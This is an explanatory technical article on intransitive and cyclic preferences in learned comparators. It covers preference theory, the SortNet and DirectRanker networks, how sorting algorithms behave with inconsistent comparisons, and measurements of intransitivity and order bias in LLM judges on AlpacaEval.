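# Transitivity violations in learned preferences and their consequences for decisions

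## What a transitive preference is, and what fails without it

Preferences are transitive if anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Someone who likes tea better than coffee, and coffee better than cocoa, should also like tea better than cocoa. If all their preferences follow this rule, they can rank their options in one list from best to worst. Economists and decision theorists mostly assume transitivity. But people do sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and then C to A, and so can machine-learning systems that learn from examples which of two things is better. These systems recommend films, grade chatbot answers and supply the training signal for large language models. Unless the designers build in transitivity, training does not guarantee that a system's separate judgments fit into one ranking, and when they form a cycle, there may be no best option to choose.

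*A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli and Azzimonti, 2026) describes two broad ways to learn preferences from data. A model can learn a utility function, which gives every option a score, and predict that the option with the higher score wins. These predictions are always transitive, because if A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C, then A scores higher than C. Alternatively, a model called a comparator can take two options at once and output the better one. Benavoli and Azzimonti say this second approach is the predominant one in machine learning, because it turns the problem into ordinary classification. However, a comparator has to learn transitivity from the data, which takes a lot of data.

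### Weak preference, strict preference and cycles

A preference relation is a rule that determines which of two options is better. Most of the theory starts from weak preference, written A ≿ B and read "A is at least as good as B". The standard treatment, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), derives two further relations from it. Strict preference, A ≻ B, holds when A ≿ B holds and B ≿ A does not. Indifference, A ~ B, holds when A ≿ B and B ≿ A both hold, meaning the two options tie.

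Weak preference (≿) is reflexive if every option is at least as good as itself, and transitive if A ≿ C whenever A ≿ B and B ≿ C. A relation with both properties is a preorder. A preorder may leave some pairs unranked. For example, a person may have no idea whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda. A preorder that ranks every pair is complete, and a complete preorder is an ordinary ranking with ties allowed.

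A cycle is a chain of strict preferences that returns to its start, such as A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A, and a relation without one is acyclic. A relation can fail to be transitive without containing a cycle. If A ≻ B and B ≻ C, but nobody has compared A with C, the relation is not transitive, but adding A ≻ C fixes it. If the relation already contains C ≻ A, adding preferences won't help, and at least one of these three preferences must be removed.

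Judgements that are each sensible can together form a cycle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells Schumm's example of a buyer comparing three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each with one red, one green and one blue ball. The buyer sees only one difference between boxes 1 and 2, which is that box 1 has the nicer red ball, and so prefers box 1. Boxes 2 and 3 seem to differ only in the green ball, which is nicer in box 2, and boxes 3 and 1 only in the blue ball, which is nicer in box 3. The buyer therefore prefers box 1 to box 2, box 2 to box 3, and box 3 to box 1.

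### When there is an option that nothing beats

An option is unbeaten in a set if no member of the set is strictly better. Nishimura and Ok (2022) note in *A class of dissimilarity semimetrics for preference relations* that economists generally take the choice a preference induces from a menu to be the menu's unbeaten options. If the set of all options is finite, every non-empty menu has an unbeaten option exactly when the strict preference relation has no cycle.

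If there is a cycle, each option on it loses to a neighbour, so the subset made up of those options has no unbeaten option. Conversely, if some non-empty subset has no unbeaten option, we can start at any member and keep stepping to one that beats it, because every member loses to another in the subset. Since the subset is finite, this walk eventually reaches a member it has already visited, and the stretch between the two visits is a cycle.

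*Global preferential consistency for the topological sorting-based maximal spanning tree problem* (2012) gives this equivalence together with a third condition, that some full ranking agrees with every strict preference in the relation. Topological sorting finds such a ranking by moving an unbeaten option from the set to the next place in the ranking, then repeating with the options that remain. When several options are unbeaten, any of them can go next, so the data may allow many rankings. If the relation contains a cycle, the procedure stops before the ranking is complete because every remaining option loses to another.

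A utility function assigns each option A a number u(A) such that A ≿ B exactly when u(A) ≥ u(B). On a finite set, such a function exists exactly when ≿ is a complete preorder. The condition is necessary because "greater than or equal to" is complete and transitive on numbers. To see that it is sufficient, let u(A) be the number of options that A is at least as good as. If A ≿ B, then by transitivity every option counted in u(B) is also counted in u(A), so u(A) ≥ u(B). If A ≿ B fails, then completeness gives B ≻ A, and u(B) counts every option counted in u(A) plus B itself, so u(B) > u(A).

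Benavoli and Azzimonti put the same condition in terms of strict preference, which must be asymmetric (A ≻ B excludes B ≻ A) and negatively transitive (if A ≻ B, then any third option is either worse than A or better than B). They also warn that only the order of the numbers carries meaning. Doubling or cubing a set of positive utilities changes nothing about the preferences behind them. Infinite sets need extra conditions, and Gérard Debreu's well-known counterexample, a lexicographic preference, belongs there. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy places it on a finite set, which must be a slip, as the counting argument rules it out.)

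Acyclicity is therefore the weaker condition. If a relation on a finite set is acyclic, numbering the options by their place in the sorted list gives scores for which A ≻ B implies u(A) > u(B). The converse may fail, since two options can have different scores without either being strictly preferred. A cyclic relation has no scores that satisfy even the first implication.

This bears on an old dispute about whether rational preferences must be transitive. One argument that they must is the money pump, in which a dealer charges someone with cyclic preferences for trades that lead back to where they started. Another common argument is that preferences ought to guide choice, and A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A gives no guidance to a person choosing among the three. That argument is sound, but it supports only acyclicity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise objects that guiding choice takes much less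 than full transitivity. Donald Davidson made the bolder claim that transitivity is part of what "preferred to" means, just as it is part of what "longer than" means. He may be right, but it hardly matters whether we call a trained comparator's outputs preferences, because other software acts on them either way.

### An option ranked above itself

If transitivity is applied to the cycle A ≻ B, B ≻ C, C ≻ A, each option turns out to be strictly better than itself. The first two preferences imply A ≻ C, and combining this with C ≻ A gives A ≻ A. The same steps give B ≻ B and C ≻ C. Ordinary theory excludes these self-strict preferences through asymmetry, the rule that A ≻ B excludes B ≻ A. Substituting A for B in this rule makes A ≻ A exclude itself.

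Whether a learned relation can contain A ≻ A depends on what the model learns. If it learns the weak relation and a programmer derives the strict one by the definition above, A ≻ A cannot appear, however badly the model has learned ≿, because A ≿ A would have to both hold and fail. Longer cycles can still appear. For example, if the model outputs A ≿ B without B ≿ A, B ≿ C without C ≿ B, and C ≿ A without A ≿ C, the derived strict relation contains the cycle A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A.

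Now suppose that the model learns the strict relation directly, say as a network that takes two inputs and outputs the probability that the left one is better. Its output for the pair (A, A) need not be one half. If the output is 0.53, and the surrounding program counts anything above one half as a win, the relation contains A ≻ A even without a cycle. Designers can exclude this by building in asymmetry, so that swapping the two inputs always turns an output p into 1 − p. The output for (A, A) must then equal one minus itself, which makes it one half. Benavoli and Azzimonti describe a construction by Pahikkala and colleagues that guarantees asymmetry but not transitivity in general, so a model of that type can still have cycles even though it never ranks an option strictly above itself.

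The result also depends on whether someone imposes transitivity before or after deriving strict preferences from weak ones. Closing the strict relation under transitivity turns a cycle into A ≻ A, as above. Closing the weak relation first adds A ≿ C to C ≿ A, does the same for the other two pairs, and so makes all three options tie. This removes the contradiction, along with every strict preference in the cycle. In 1976, the economist Kotaro Suzumura identified the condition under which this loss is avoidable. His condition forbids any chain that begins with a strict step and returns to its start through steps that are strict or tied. *Existence of Richter-Peleg Representation for General Preferences* (2025) restates his theorem that a relation satisfies the condition exactly when some complete preorder extends it and keeps its strict preferences.

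### Violations that do little harm

Unlike acyclicity, Suzumura's condition counts ties. Someone who likes sweet coffee but cannot taste a difference of one gram of sugar may be indifferent between 7 and 8 grams, and between 8 and 9, yet prefer 9 to 7. Weak preference is not transitive here, since 7 ≿ 8 and 8 ≿ 9 hold but 7 ≿ 9 does not. No complete preorder can keep all of these judgements, because the chain 9 ≻ 7 ~ 8 ~ 9 violates Suzumura's condition.

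The drinker can still choose a cup, though. The strict part of the relation contains a single preference, 9 ≻ 7, and is transitive. Amartya Sen called a relation quasi-transitive if its strict part is transitive, whether or not indifference is. Such a relation cannot have a cycle of strict preferences, because transitivity would then imply A ≻ A, which a strict relation derived from a weak one never contains. So there is always an unbeaten option. In the example, 8 grams and 9 grams are both unbeaten, and the drinker cannot taste the difference between them.

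No utility function represents the drinker's preferences, because it would have to give 7, 8 and 9 grams the same number and also give 9 a higher number than 7. A utility function can represent them if we change the definition slightly, so that A ≻ B holds only when u(A) exceeds u(B) by more than a fixed threshold, the just noticeable difference. With u equal to the grams of sugar and a threshold of one gram, this definition gives all three judgements correctly. Representing acyclic relations in general requires letting the threshold vary with the pair. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a relation on a finite set can be represented this way exactly when it is acyclic.

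Intransitive indifference is harmless only while the ties stay ties. Warren Quinn imagined a "self-torturer" who wears a device with settings from 0 to 1000. Each step up adds a negligible amount of pain and brings $10,000. This would resemble the sugar case without the money, but the money makes every step up a strict preference. Since the self-torturer would eventually give back the whole fortune to return to 0, the preferences form a cycle through all 1,001 settings. Schumm's ornaments work in a similar way. Box 1 has a nicer red ball than box 2, but the red ball in box 3 ties with both. The same pattern holds for green and for blue, so each colour alone is a harmless case of intransitive indifference, and the harm comes from adding them up. A comparator that cannot output a tie always faces some of this risk, because it must settle every near-tie one way or the other.

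A cycle can also be harmless if it lies entirely below the best option. Suppose A beats B, C and D, while B ≻ C ≻ D ≻ B. A is still unbeaten, so a person who only wants the best option need never discover the cycle. *Preference aggregation theory without acyclicity* (2011), which deals with group decisions, requires each member's preference to have an unbeaten option but allows a cycle among the others. The cycle becomes a problem when A is unavailable or when someone asks for the full ranking.

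Nishimura and Ok offer a way to quantify this. Their distance between two preference relations is the number of options, summed over all menus, that are unbeaten under one relation but not the other. In a strict ranking of five options, swapping the top two changes the choice from eight menus, for a distance of 16, while swapping the bottom two changes it from only one, for a distance of 2. The two swaps are equal under the older Kemeny–Snell distance, which counts reversed pairs. The same reasoning applies to cycles. If the top three of the five options form a cycle, four menus have no unbeaten option (the three by themselves, and the three with either or both of the others). If the bottom three form a cycle, only one menu has no unbeaten option.

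### Win rates and the three-option example

Real data seldom show A ≻ B in every comparison, whether many people compare the two answers or one judge compares them many times. The share of comparisons that A wins is its win rate over B, written P(A, B) here. Leaving draws aside, P(B, A) is 1 − P(A, B). The margin is the win rate minus one half. The usual way to get a yes-or-no relation from win rates is to say that A beats B when its win rate is above 50%.

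Transitivity then comes in more than one strength. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that if P(A, B) and P(B, C) are both at least one half, P(A, C) is too. This constrains the direction of the third comparison but not its size. Under the same condition, strong stochastic transitivity requires P(A, C) to be at least as high as the higher of P(A, B) and P(B, C). The reasoning is that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A and C differ in value more than either neighbouring pair does, and the larger difference should be easier to see.

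Most practical methods assume something stronger still. The Bradley–Terry model, from a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, gives each option a single score s and sets

P(A, B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)).

Two options with equal scores each win half the time, and the higher-scoring option's win rate rises towards 1 as the gap grows. The model is equivalent to a lottery in which an option with score s holds w = e^s tickets, so A beats B with probability w_A / (w_A + w_B). Benavoli and Azzimonti class it among the random utility models, which assume that a person has a real utility for each option and perceives it with some noise. Because the gap from A to C is the sum of the gaps from A to B and from B to C, the model satisfies strong stochastic transitivity whatever the scores are, and it can never represent a cycle.

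With three options, such as three answers to the same question, A might beat B in 80% of comparisons, B might beat C in 70%, and C might beat A in 60%. Each row of the table shows the share of comparisons that the row's option wins.

| | against A | against B | against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | 80% | 40% |
| **B** | 20% | – | 70% |
| **C** | 60% | 30% | – |

Every row has an entry below 50%. A loses to C, B loses to A, and C loses to B, so there is no Condorcet winner, the voting theory term for an option that beats every other one in pairwise comparison. A knockout does not settle the matter either, because whichever option sits out the first round wins. For example, if A and B meet first, A goes through and loses to C.

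The Bradley–Terry model fits these data poorly. Under the model, odds multiply along a chain, so odds of 4 to 1 for A over B and 7 to 3 for B over C imply odds of 28 to 3 for A over C, a win rate a little above 90%. In the data, A beats C 40% of the time. No set of scores can fit all three win rates, because the model's odds around any closed loop multiply to exactly 1, but here they multiply to 14.

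If A had beaten C in 60% of comparisons instead of losing 60% of them, the order A, B, C would agree with all three results, and weak stochastic transitivity would hold. Strong stochastic transitivity would still fail, because 60% is less than 80%. The Bradley–Terry model would also still get the win rates wrong, though some scores would put the options in the right order.

In learned preferences, cycles like this one have four common sources. Noise can produce a cycle among three equally good options. If a single coin flip decides each pair, two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles. Order bias, a judge's tendency to favour whichever option comes first (or second), also yields a cycle among equally good options when A is shown before B, B before C, and C before A. Using several criteria can produce a cycle when a different one decides each pair, as with the ornaments. A majority vote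 among several raters can produce one even when each rater's own ranking is transitive. This is Condorcet's voting paradox, the starting point of *A simple proof of Sen's possibility theorem on majority decisions*.

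## Neural comparators used to sort and rank

A sorting routine orders a list by repeatedly testing which of two items comes first. To sort web pages or chatbot answers, a programmer can use a trained comparator for this test. The routine will turn the comparator's outputs into a ranked list, but it assumes that those outputs are consistent with a single ranking. A designer can hope that the comparator learns this consistency or build it in. Two neural networks from research on web search, SortNet and DirectRanker, illustrate these approaches.

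### SortNet's comparator

*SortNet* (Rigutini, Papini and colleagues, 2023; journal version 2011) describes a comparator called CmpNN, short for "comparative neural network". Each item is a list of numerical features. The network takes the features of two items x and y side by side, passes them through one hidden layer, and produces two outputs. N≻(x, y) estimates the probability that x is better, and N≺(x, y) estimates the probability that y is better. The larger output determines which item is preferred.

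The hidden neurons come in pairs of twins. If a neuron applies one set of weights to x and another to y, its twin applies the same two sets the other way round. The twins also have each other's weights on their connections to the two outputs, and they share the same bias, which is a constant that a neuron adds to its weighted inputs. So when x and y change places, each neuron produces what its twin produced before, and the outputs trade values:

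N≻(x, y) = N≺(y, x).

This has the same effect as the asymmetry described in the previous section. CmpNN never ranks an item above itself, but it can still have cycles. We can show algebraically that N≻ exceeds N≺ exactly when f(x, y) − f(y, x) is positive, where f is an ordinary network with half the hidden neurons and no constraints. CmpNN is therefore an unconstrained comparator with a built-in correction for order, and f may well contain a cycle that the correction doesn't remove.

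Rigutini and colleagues prove that with enough hidden neurons, their network can approximate practically any function whose outputs swap in this way. The proof starts with an unconstrained network that approximates half of the target function, then gives each hidden neuron a twin so that the two halves add up to the target. The theorem also covers comparators with cycles, since they can satisfy the swapping condition.

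### DirectRanker's hidden utility function

Köppel, Segner and colleagues (2019), in *Pairwise Learning to Rank by Neural Networks Revisited*, take the other approach. Their DirectRanker processes each item separately before comparing the two. One network, f, turns the features of x into a list of numbers f(x), and the same network turns the features of y into f(y). A single output neuron, o, receives the difference:

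r(x, y) = o(f(x) − f(y)).

A result of zero or more means that x is at least as good as y. The output neuron has a list of weights w but no bias. Its activation function τ must be odd, meaning that τ(−t) = −τ(t), and must keep the sign of its input. If we write g(x) for the weighted sum w·f(x), then r(x, y) = τ(g(x) − g(y)), and three properties follow:

- Every item ties with itself, because r(x, x) = τ(0) = 0.
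- Swapping the items reverses the result, because r(y, x) = τ(−(g(x) − g(y))) = −r(x, y).
- The relation is transitive. If r(x, y) ≥ 0 and r(y, z) ≥ 0, then g(x) − g(y) and g(y) − g(z) are both at least zero, because τ keeps signs. So is their sum, g(x) − g(z), and therefore r(x, z) ≥ 0.

DirectRanker ranks x at least as high as y exactly when g(x) ≥ g(y), so g is a utility function, even though the training data contain only pairs and no utilities. Damke and Hüllermeier (2021), in *Ranking Structured Objects with Graph Neural Networks*, point out that a program can therefore compute g once for each item and then sort the numbers without calling the comparator again. They also show that CmpNN becomes a DirectRanker if some of its weights are set to zero so that each hidden neuron takes in only one of the two items. Any cycle in CmpNN must therefore come from neurons that take in both items.

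Köppel and colleagues prove that on any finite set of items with distinct features, DirectRanker can approximate a function that represents any complete, transitive order. But like any model that gives each option a score, it cannot represent a cycle, so it must get at least one of the results in the three-option example wrong.

Ceberio and Kreinovich, in *A Modification of Backpropagation Enables Neural Networks to Learn Preferences*, recommend the same remedy for learning one person's preferences. They train a network to score each option separately, and adjust it whenever the preferred option's score doesn't exceed the other's by at least a fixed amount. If the person's choices form a cycle, at least one pair will always require another adjustment, so they advise stopping once the weights have settled.

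### What the early tests found

Rigutini and colleagues tested SortNet on two collections of web search results, TD2003 (50 queries) and TD2004 (75 queries). Each TD2003 query came with 1,000 documents, about 1% of them relevant. In each round of training, the network sorted the training documents, the program added the pairs the network had got wrong to the training set, and the network trained again. Each method's first ten results received a score from 0 to 1, which was higher when relevant documents were nearer the top. On TD2004, SortNet scored 0.51 and beat five rival methods, the best of which scored 0.47. On TD2003, it scored at most 0.31, while the best rival reached 0.37.

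To see whether cycles affected the rankings, they shuffled the documents, sorted them again, and also tried different sorting algorithms. The ranking usually did not change, and when it did, only 1 to 5 positions in 1,000 were different. They concluded that the network easily learns transitivity as long as the training data support it.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the labels had only two levels, relevant and irrelevant, and every training pair contained one document of each. The data therefore never included a chain x ≻ y ≻ z, and scoring relevant documents 1 and irrelevant ones 0 would explain every pair. The paper also doesn't report how many cycles the trained network's preferences contained. The test shows that a small comparator trained on data without cycles can sort almost as if its own preferences had none, but it provides little evidence about comparators trained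 on data with cycles.

Köppel and colleagues tested DirectRanker on a larger collection with 10,000 queries. It scored 0.440 on the same kind of measure, behind the 0.476 of LambdaMART, a method based on decision trees, but ahead of AdaRank at 0.400. On two smaller collections, the differences were too small to be meaningful. RankNet, a design from 2005, scored only 0.157 on the large collection. RankNet is a special case of DirectRanker, with a particular activation function, loss and training method, so it is just as transitive. The gap between them must have a cause other than transitivity, such as the training method or the software.

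Damke and Hüllermeier compared DirectRanker and CmpNN in 2021 by using them to rank graphs, mostly molecules, by properties such as solubility. They tested each comparator with three kinds of graph-processing network on five datasets. DirectRanker agreed better with the true ranking in nine of the fifteen combinations and CmpNN in five, with one tie, but many of the differences were small enough to be noise. Every true ranking came from a numerical value, so there were no cycles to learn, and CmpNN's ability to form them had no obvious benefit or harm. Damke and Hüllermeier recommend DirectRanker wherever it is safe to assume transitivity, mainly because it sorts faster.

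All of these results come from an earlier generation of comparators. SortNet's had at most 10 or 20 pairs of hidden neurons and used hand-designed features. Today the comparator is often a large language model, which has neither SortNet's paired neurons nor DirectRanker's hidden utility function.

### How an option comes to beat itself

Adding a bias b to DirectRanker's output neuron, so that r(x, y) = τ(g(x) − g(y) + b), shows how self-strict preferences arise. If b is positive, r(x, x) is positive too, and every item beats itself. When two items' scores differ by less than b, whichever comes first beats the other. A negative b does much less damage, because an item then wins only if its score is ahead by more than |b|, like the sweeter cup of coffee in the previous section.

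Training can easily produce a positive bias. Köppel and colleagues note that DirectRanker can be trained with the more relevant document always on the left, because its architecture reverses the output when the pair is reversed. An unconstrained comparator trained this way could fit all the data perfectly by always choosing the left item. Milder imbalances in the training data push the output in the same direction. Training pairs normally contain two different items, so nothing corrects the output for (x, x).

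With language models, the prompt alone can cause inconsistent rankings. A model that must answer "first" or "second" has to rank a text above itself if both texts are the same. The same forced choice can let two different texts each beat the other when their order is swapped. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of language-model judges, found that they chose the first text shown in both orders in 15.0% of comparisons.

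The usual repair is to run the comparator in both orders and use the difference, f(x, y) − f(y, x). For any f, this difference is zero when x and y are the same and changes sign when they are swapped, so no item is strictly preferred to itself and no two items are each preferred to the other. Lall, Farrell and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Algorithms*, do this with a language model's probability of answering "yes" when asked whether one item ranks above another. If this probability is p in one order and q in the other, they use (p + 1 − q)/2, which is one half plus half the difference. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) likewise queries the judge twice for each pair of answers.

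Symmetrising a comparator, by averaging its outputs over both presentation orders, does not remove cycles of three. Suppose a comparator outputs the win rates from the three-option example, but adds 15 percentage points for whichever option comes first. Averaging cancels the 15 points and leaves the original win rates, which still form a cycle.

| Pair | Output with the first-named option first | Output for the other option when it comes first | Symmetrised output for the first-named option |
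|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 95% | 35% | 80% |
| B and C | 85% | 45% | 70% |
| C and A | 75% | 55% | 60% |
| A and A | 65% | 65% | 50% |

Before symmetrising, A beats itself, and whichever of A and C comes first beats the other. Symmetrising removes both problems, but the resulting win rates are exactly those of the original example, so A still beats B, B still beats C and C still beats A.

Symmetrising can uncover a cycle. If a program always shows the options in alphabetical order, the biased comparator prefers A to B (95%), B to C (85%) and A to C (55%). These preferences are transitive, but A's win over C comes entirely from its position. Symmetrising can also remove a cycle, since order bias can create one among options that are about equally good. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that for stronger judges, switching positions systematically reduced intransitivity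 more than assigning them at random, so on balance symmetrising seems to remove more cycles than it uncovers.

### What sorting software requires

The standard sort in C++ requires its comparator to be a strict weak ordering, which means that no item may come before itself, and that both "comes before" and "neither comes before the other" must be transitive. On a finite list, a comparator meets this requirement exactly when some utility function represents it. DirectRanker meets it by construction, but CmpNN might not. Even the coffee drinker's preferences fail, because their ties are not transitive.

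If a comparator breaks the rule, C++ doesn't define what happens next. The sort may produce a badly ordered list or crash. In the widely used GNU version, one loop moves along the list as long as the current item comes before a chosen item, called the pivot. The loop doesn't check for the end of the list, because with a valid comparator some item always stops it. If all the items are identical and the comparator puts each before itself, the loop runs past the end of the list into whatever is next in memory.

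Java has similar rules. Swapping two items must reverse the sign of the result, the comparison must be transitive, and two items that tie must compare the same way with any third item. CmpNN is guaranteed to meet only the first of these. Since 2011, Java's standard sort has sometimes stopped with the error "Comparison method violates its general contract!" when it finds a contradiction while merging two sorted parts of the list. But the documentation makes this check optional, and the check misses many violations. The standard implementation sorts lists of fewer than 32 items by insertion, without merging, so the three-option example would never trigger the error.

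### The order of matches can decide the winner

Quicksort can finish without making the comparison that would reveal the contradiction. It picks a pivot, compares every other item with it, puts the winners above the pivot and the losers below, and then sorts each group in the same way. With A as the pivot in the three-option example, C goes above and B below, so the ranking is C, A, B. Quicksort never compares B with C because each group has only one member. With B as the pivot the ranking is A, B, C, and with C as the pivot it is B, C, A. The ranking therefore depends on the choice of pivot, although all three rankings look equally complete. *Likert or Not* (2025) points out that if the comparisons are transitive, the number of pivots makes no difference to the final ranking of a completed quicksort.

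A knockout tournament, often used to find just the best option, has the same problem. The table shows the winner for each choice of first match if the option with the higher win rate always advances. The last three columns give each option's chance of winning overall if a single comparison decides each match, using the win rates from the example.

| First match | Goes through | Wins overall | A's chance | B's chance | C's chance |
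|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | A | C | 32% | 14% | 54% |
| B against C | B | A | 68% | 14% | 18% |
| C against A | C | B | 32% | 50% | 18% |

So whoever arranges the matches picks the winner, or at least the favourite. For example, if A and B meet first, C wins with probability 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.54. Drawing the first match at random removes the arranger's influence, and A then wins 44% of the time, C 30% and B 26%. But the result now depends on a random draw, and a user who sees only the winner cannot tell that another draw might have produced a different one.

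### Sorting with language models

How much this matters depends on how often a language model's comparisons conflict and on what the ranking is for. Lall and colleagues ran a knockout in which Qwen3 models had to find the largest of up to 1,000 whole numbers, and the errors were close to zero. Numbers have a true order, so any cycle is a mistake. The team also sorted lists of 100 texts, such as product reviews by star rating and cities by population, using KwickSort, a version of quicksort that limits how far the result can be from the best possible ranking even when comparisons are intransitive. Symmetrising greatly improved its accuracy.

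In the same experiments, the model also scored each text separately, and the program sorted the texts by score. Like DirectRanker, this method is transitive by construction. Yet KwickSort with a 4-billion-parameter model beat separate scoring with a 32-billion-parameter model on three of the four datasets and matched it on the fourth. A method that guarantees a ranking through transitivity may therefore still produce a poor one.

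Wisznia, Bolaños and colleagues (2025), in *Are Optimal Algorithms Still Optimal?*, had five language models reorder the top 100 search results for each query, using quicksort, heapsort and bubblesort. Within each dataset, the quality of the top ten was fairly similar whichever algorithm they used. Bubblesort did notably well on some datasets, and they suggest that comparing neighbouring items may make it more robust to intransitivity. They left measuring the damage from intransitive comparisons to future work. I expect average quality scores to miss much of this damage, because two rankings can score equally well but place a particular document quite differently.

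Some newer methods check for contradictions during the sort. *Access Paths for Efficient Ordering with Large Language Models* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a variant of quicksort in which the language model compares each item with the pivot and also with a few items from the other side of the pivot. If an item is worse than the pivot, it should also be worse than everything above the pivot. When the results conflict, the program places the other items first and then takes a vote, in which the pivot counts one and a half times as much as any other item. If none of the remaining items can be placed before the others, it forces a vote on one of them. Zhao and colleagues report better accuracy than with plain quicksort, but the method requires more comparisons. In the three-option example, the check would reveal the cycle, but the vote would still have to overrule some of the results.

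Average accuracy is not enough when people's places in a queue depend on the ranking. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) studied language models in *Can LLMs Rank?* that compare homeless households for housing support, or emergency patients for treatment, two at a time. They argue that if the comparisons contain many cycles, a person's rank depends on arbitrary details of how the program resolves those cycles.

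Their first measure counts cycles of three. In any three options without a cycle, exactly one beats the other two. An option with s wins beats both others in s(s − 1)/2 triples, so subtracting the sum of these counts from the total number of triples gives the number of cycles. The coefficient of consistency is one minus the number of cycles divided by the largest possible number, so it is 1 for a perfect ranking. In the three-option example, each option has one win, the only triple is a cycle, and the coefficient is 0. In a long list, at most about a quarter of the triples can be cycles. Deciding every comparison by coin flip also makes a quarter of them cycles on average, so a coefficient near 0 means the comparisons are about as consistent as coin flips.

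The second measure is how well the rankings from separate runs agree. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If it picked a random ranking for each run and stuck to it, it would have no cycles, but its rankings would be worthless. A comparator could also produce many cycles and still lead to the same ranking every time. In the tests, Llama had the best coefficient of consistency, while Qwen's rankings agreed best from run to run. Pokharel and colleagues therefore recommend checking both measures before using a model to decide who gets help first.

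## A language model as judge in the AlpacaEval study

Language models can also rank other language models. AlpacaEval, a public leaderboard, gives every model the same 805 instructions, such as requests for information or code. An LLM judge, a language model that picks the better of two answers, then compares each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model, GPT-4-Turbo. A model's rank depends on its win rate against this baseline. Most of the models are never compared directly, so the ranking assumes that a model with a higher win rate against the baseline would also win a direct comparison.

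Yi Xu, Laura Ruis, Tim Rocktäschel and Robert Kirk tested this assumption in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, published at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025. They had GPT-4-Turbo compare the answers of every pair among 20 models from the leaderboard, from GPT-4o down to the much weaker Vicuna-13B. They also studied four groups of three models more closely, using both GPT-4-Turbo and the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo as judges.

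### Two measures of intransitivity

For each instruction, the judge reads two answers, labelled "m" and "M", and names the better one. Xu and colleagues use the probabilities that the judge assigns to the two labels, so a result can be any number from 0 to 1. They query the judge twice in each order and average the four results. They call this position switching, and it is the symmetrising described in the previous section.

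Their first measure, the percentage of non-transitive cases (PNT), is the share of instructions on which the results for three models contradict each other. A win rate from 0.475 to 0.525 counts as a tie. Each of the three comparisons can therefore end in a win, a tie or a loss, which makes 27 possible patterns. Thirteen of these fit a ranking with ties, and 14 do not. Only two of the 14 are cycles of strict preferences. The other twelve involve at least one tie, as when A beats B and B beats C, but A and C tie. (The paper also lists 14 patterns, but two of them are transitive and two intransitive ones are missing, which looks like a misprint.)

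PNT ignores how large a contradiction is. If A is certain to beat B, and B is certain to beat C, then a win rate of 0.49 for A over C counts just as much as a win rate of 0. The second measure, soft non-transitivity deviation (SNTD), is meant to capture the difference. For each pair, it takes the win rates of the other two pairs and works out what the Bradley–Terry model would predict. If s(A, C) stands for the log-odds ln[P(A, C) / (1 − P(A, C))], the prediction for A against B is

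P̂(A, B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(A, C) − s(B, C))).

(The printed formula lacks the first minus sign, so it would give B's win rate instead of A's.) SNTD is the average gap between the observed and predicted win rates over the three pairs. The gap is a Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions that is 0 when they are identical. In the three-option example, the gap is large for all three pairs. We have already seen this for A against C, and the model also predicts that A beats B 22% of the time instead of 80%, and that B beats C 14% of the time instead of 70%.

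However, SNTD measures deviation from the Bradley–Terry model, and a transitive judge can still deviate from it substantially. Suppose a judge prefers A to B, B to C and A to C, with 99% confidence each time. These preferences are transitive. But A and B do equally well against C, so the model predicts that they are evenly matched, and the judge's confidence in A over B counts as a large deviation.

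### Ties and coin flips

The table shows the results for the four groups. The percentages after the models' names are their win rates on the AlpacaEval leaderboard. "No tie band" means any win rate above one half counts as a win.

| Models | GPT-4-Turbo: PNT | No tie band | SNTD | GPT-3.5-Turbo: PNT | No tie band | SNTD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (51%), Qwen1.5-72B (27%), Mistral-7B (15%) | 3.98% | 0.25% | 0.11 | 21.37% | 1.12% | 0.27 |
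| GPT-4o (51%), Qwen1.5-72B (27%), Claude 3 Sonnet (26%) | 5.96% | 1.24% | 0.13 | 22.48% | 0.25% | 0.26 |
| Yi-34B (30%), Qwen1.5-72B (27%), Mistral-7B (15%) | 3.98% | 0.99% | 0.12 | 22.86% | 1.86% | 0.26 |
| Qwen1.5-72B (27%), Claude 3 Sonnet (26%), GPT-4 (22%) | 8.45% | 2.86% | 0.14 | 20.87% | 1.99% | 0.26 |

With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, PNT is about 4 to 8% and is highest when all three models are close. Xu and colleagues found the same pattern across all possible groups of three among the 20 models. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, PNT is 21 to 23% however far apart the models are.

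That is close to 25%, the share of cycles when a coin flip decides each comparison, but it does not show that GPT-3.5-Turbo was more or less guessing, because PNT counts ties and coin flips never tie. If wins, ties and losses were equally likely, PNT would be 14/27, or 52%. A judge that tied slightly more than nine times in ten and guessed the rest of the time would have a PNT of 21 to 23%. The 25% figure is fairly compared only with the results that have no tie band, where exact ties are rare and nearly every violation is a full cycle. In those results GPT-3.5-Turbo's PNT is 0.25 to 1.99%, far below 25%, and in two of the four groups it has fewer cycles than GPT-4-Turbo.

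The likely reason is that GPT-3.5-Turbo's judgments depend mostly on which answer comes first. Averaging over both orders cancels this effect and leaves most win rates close to one half. Xu and colleagues suspect that other fixed biases, such as a preference for longer answers, then determine whether a win rate falls above or below one half. A judge that always picked the longer answer would never produce a cycle, because answers can always be ordered by length, but its ranking would measure only length.

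### Order bias and position switching

Xu and colleagues call a preference consistent if the judge favors the same answer when the two answers swap places. They call an instruction consistent if this holds for all three pairs of answers. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge, more than 96% of instructions are inconsistent. GPT-4-Turbo does much better, but for the group of three close models, only 217 of the 805 instructions are consistent.

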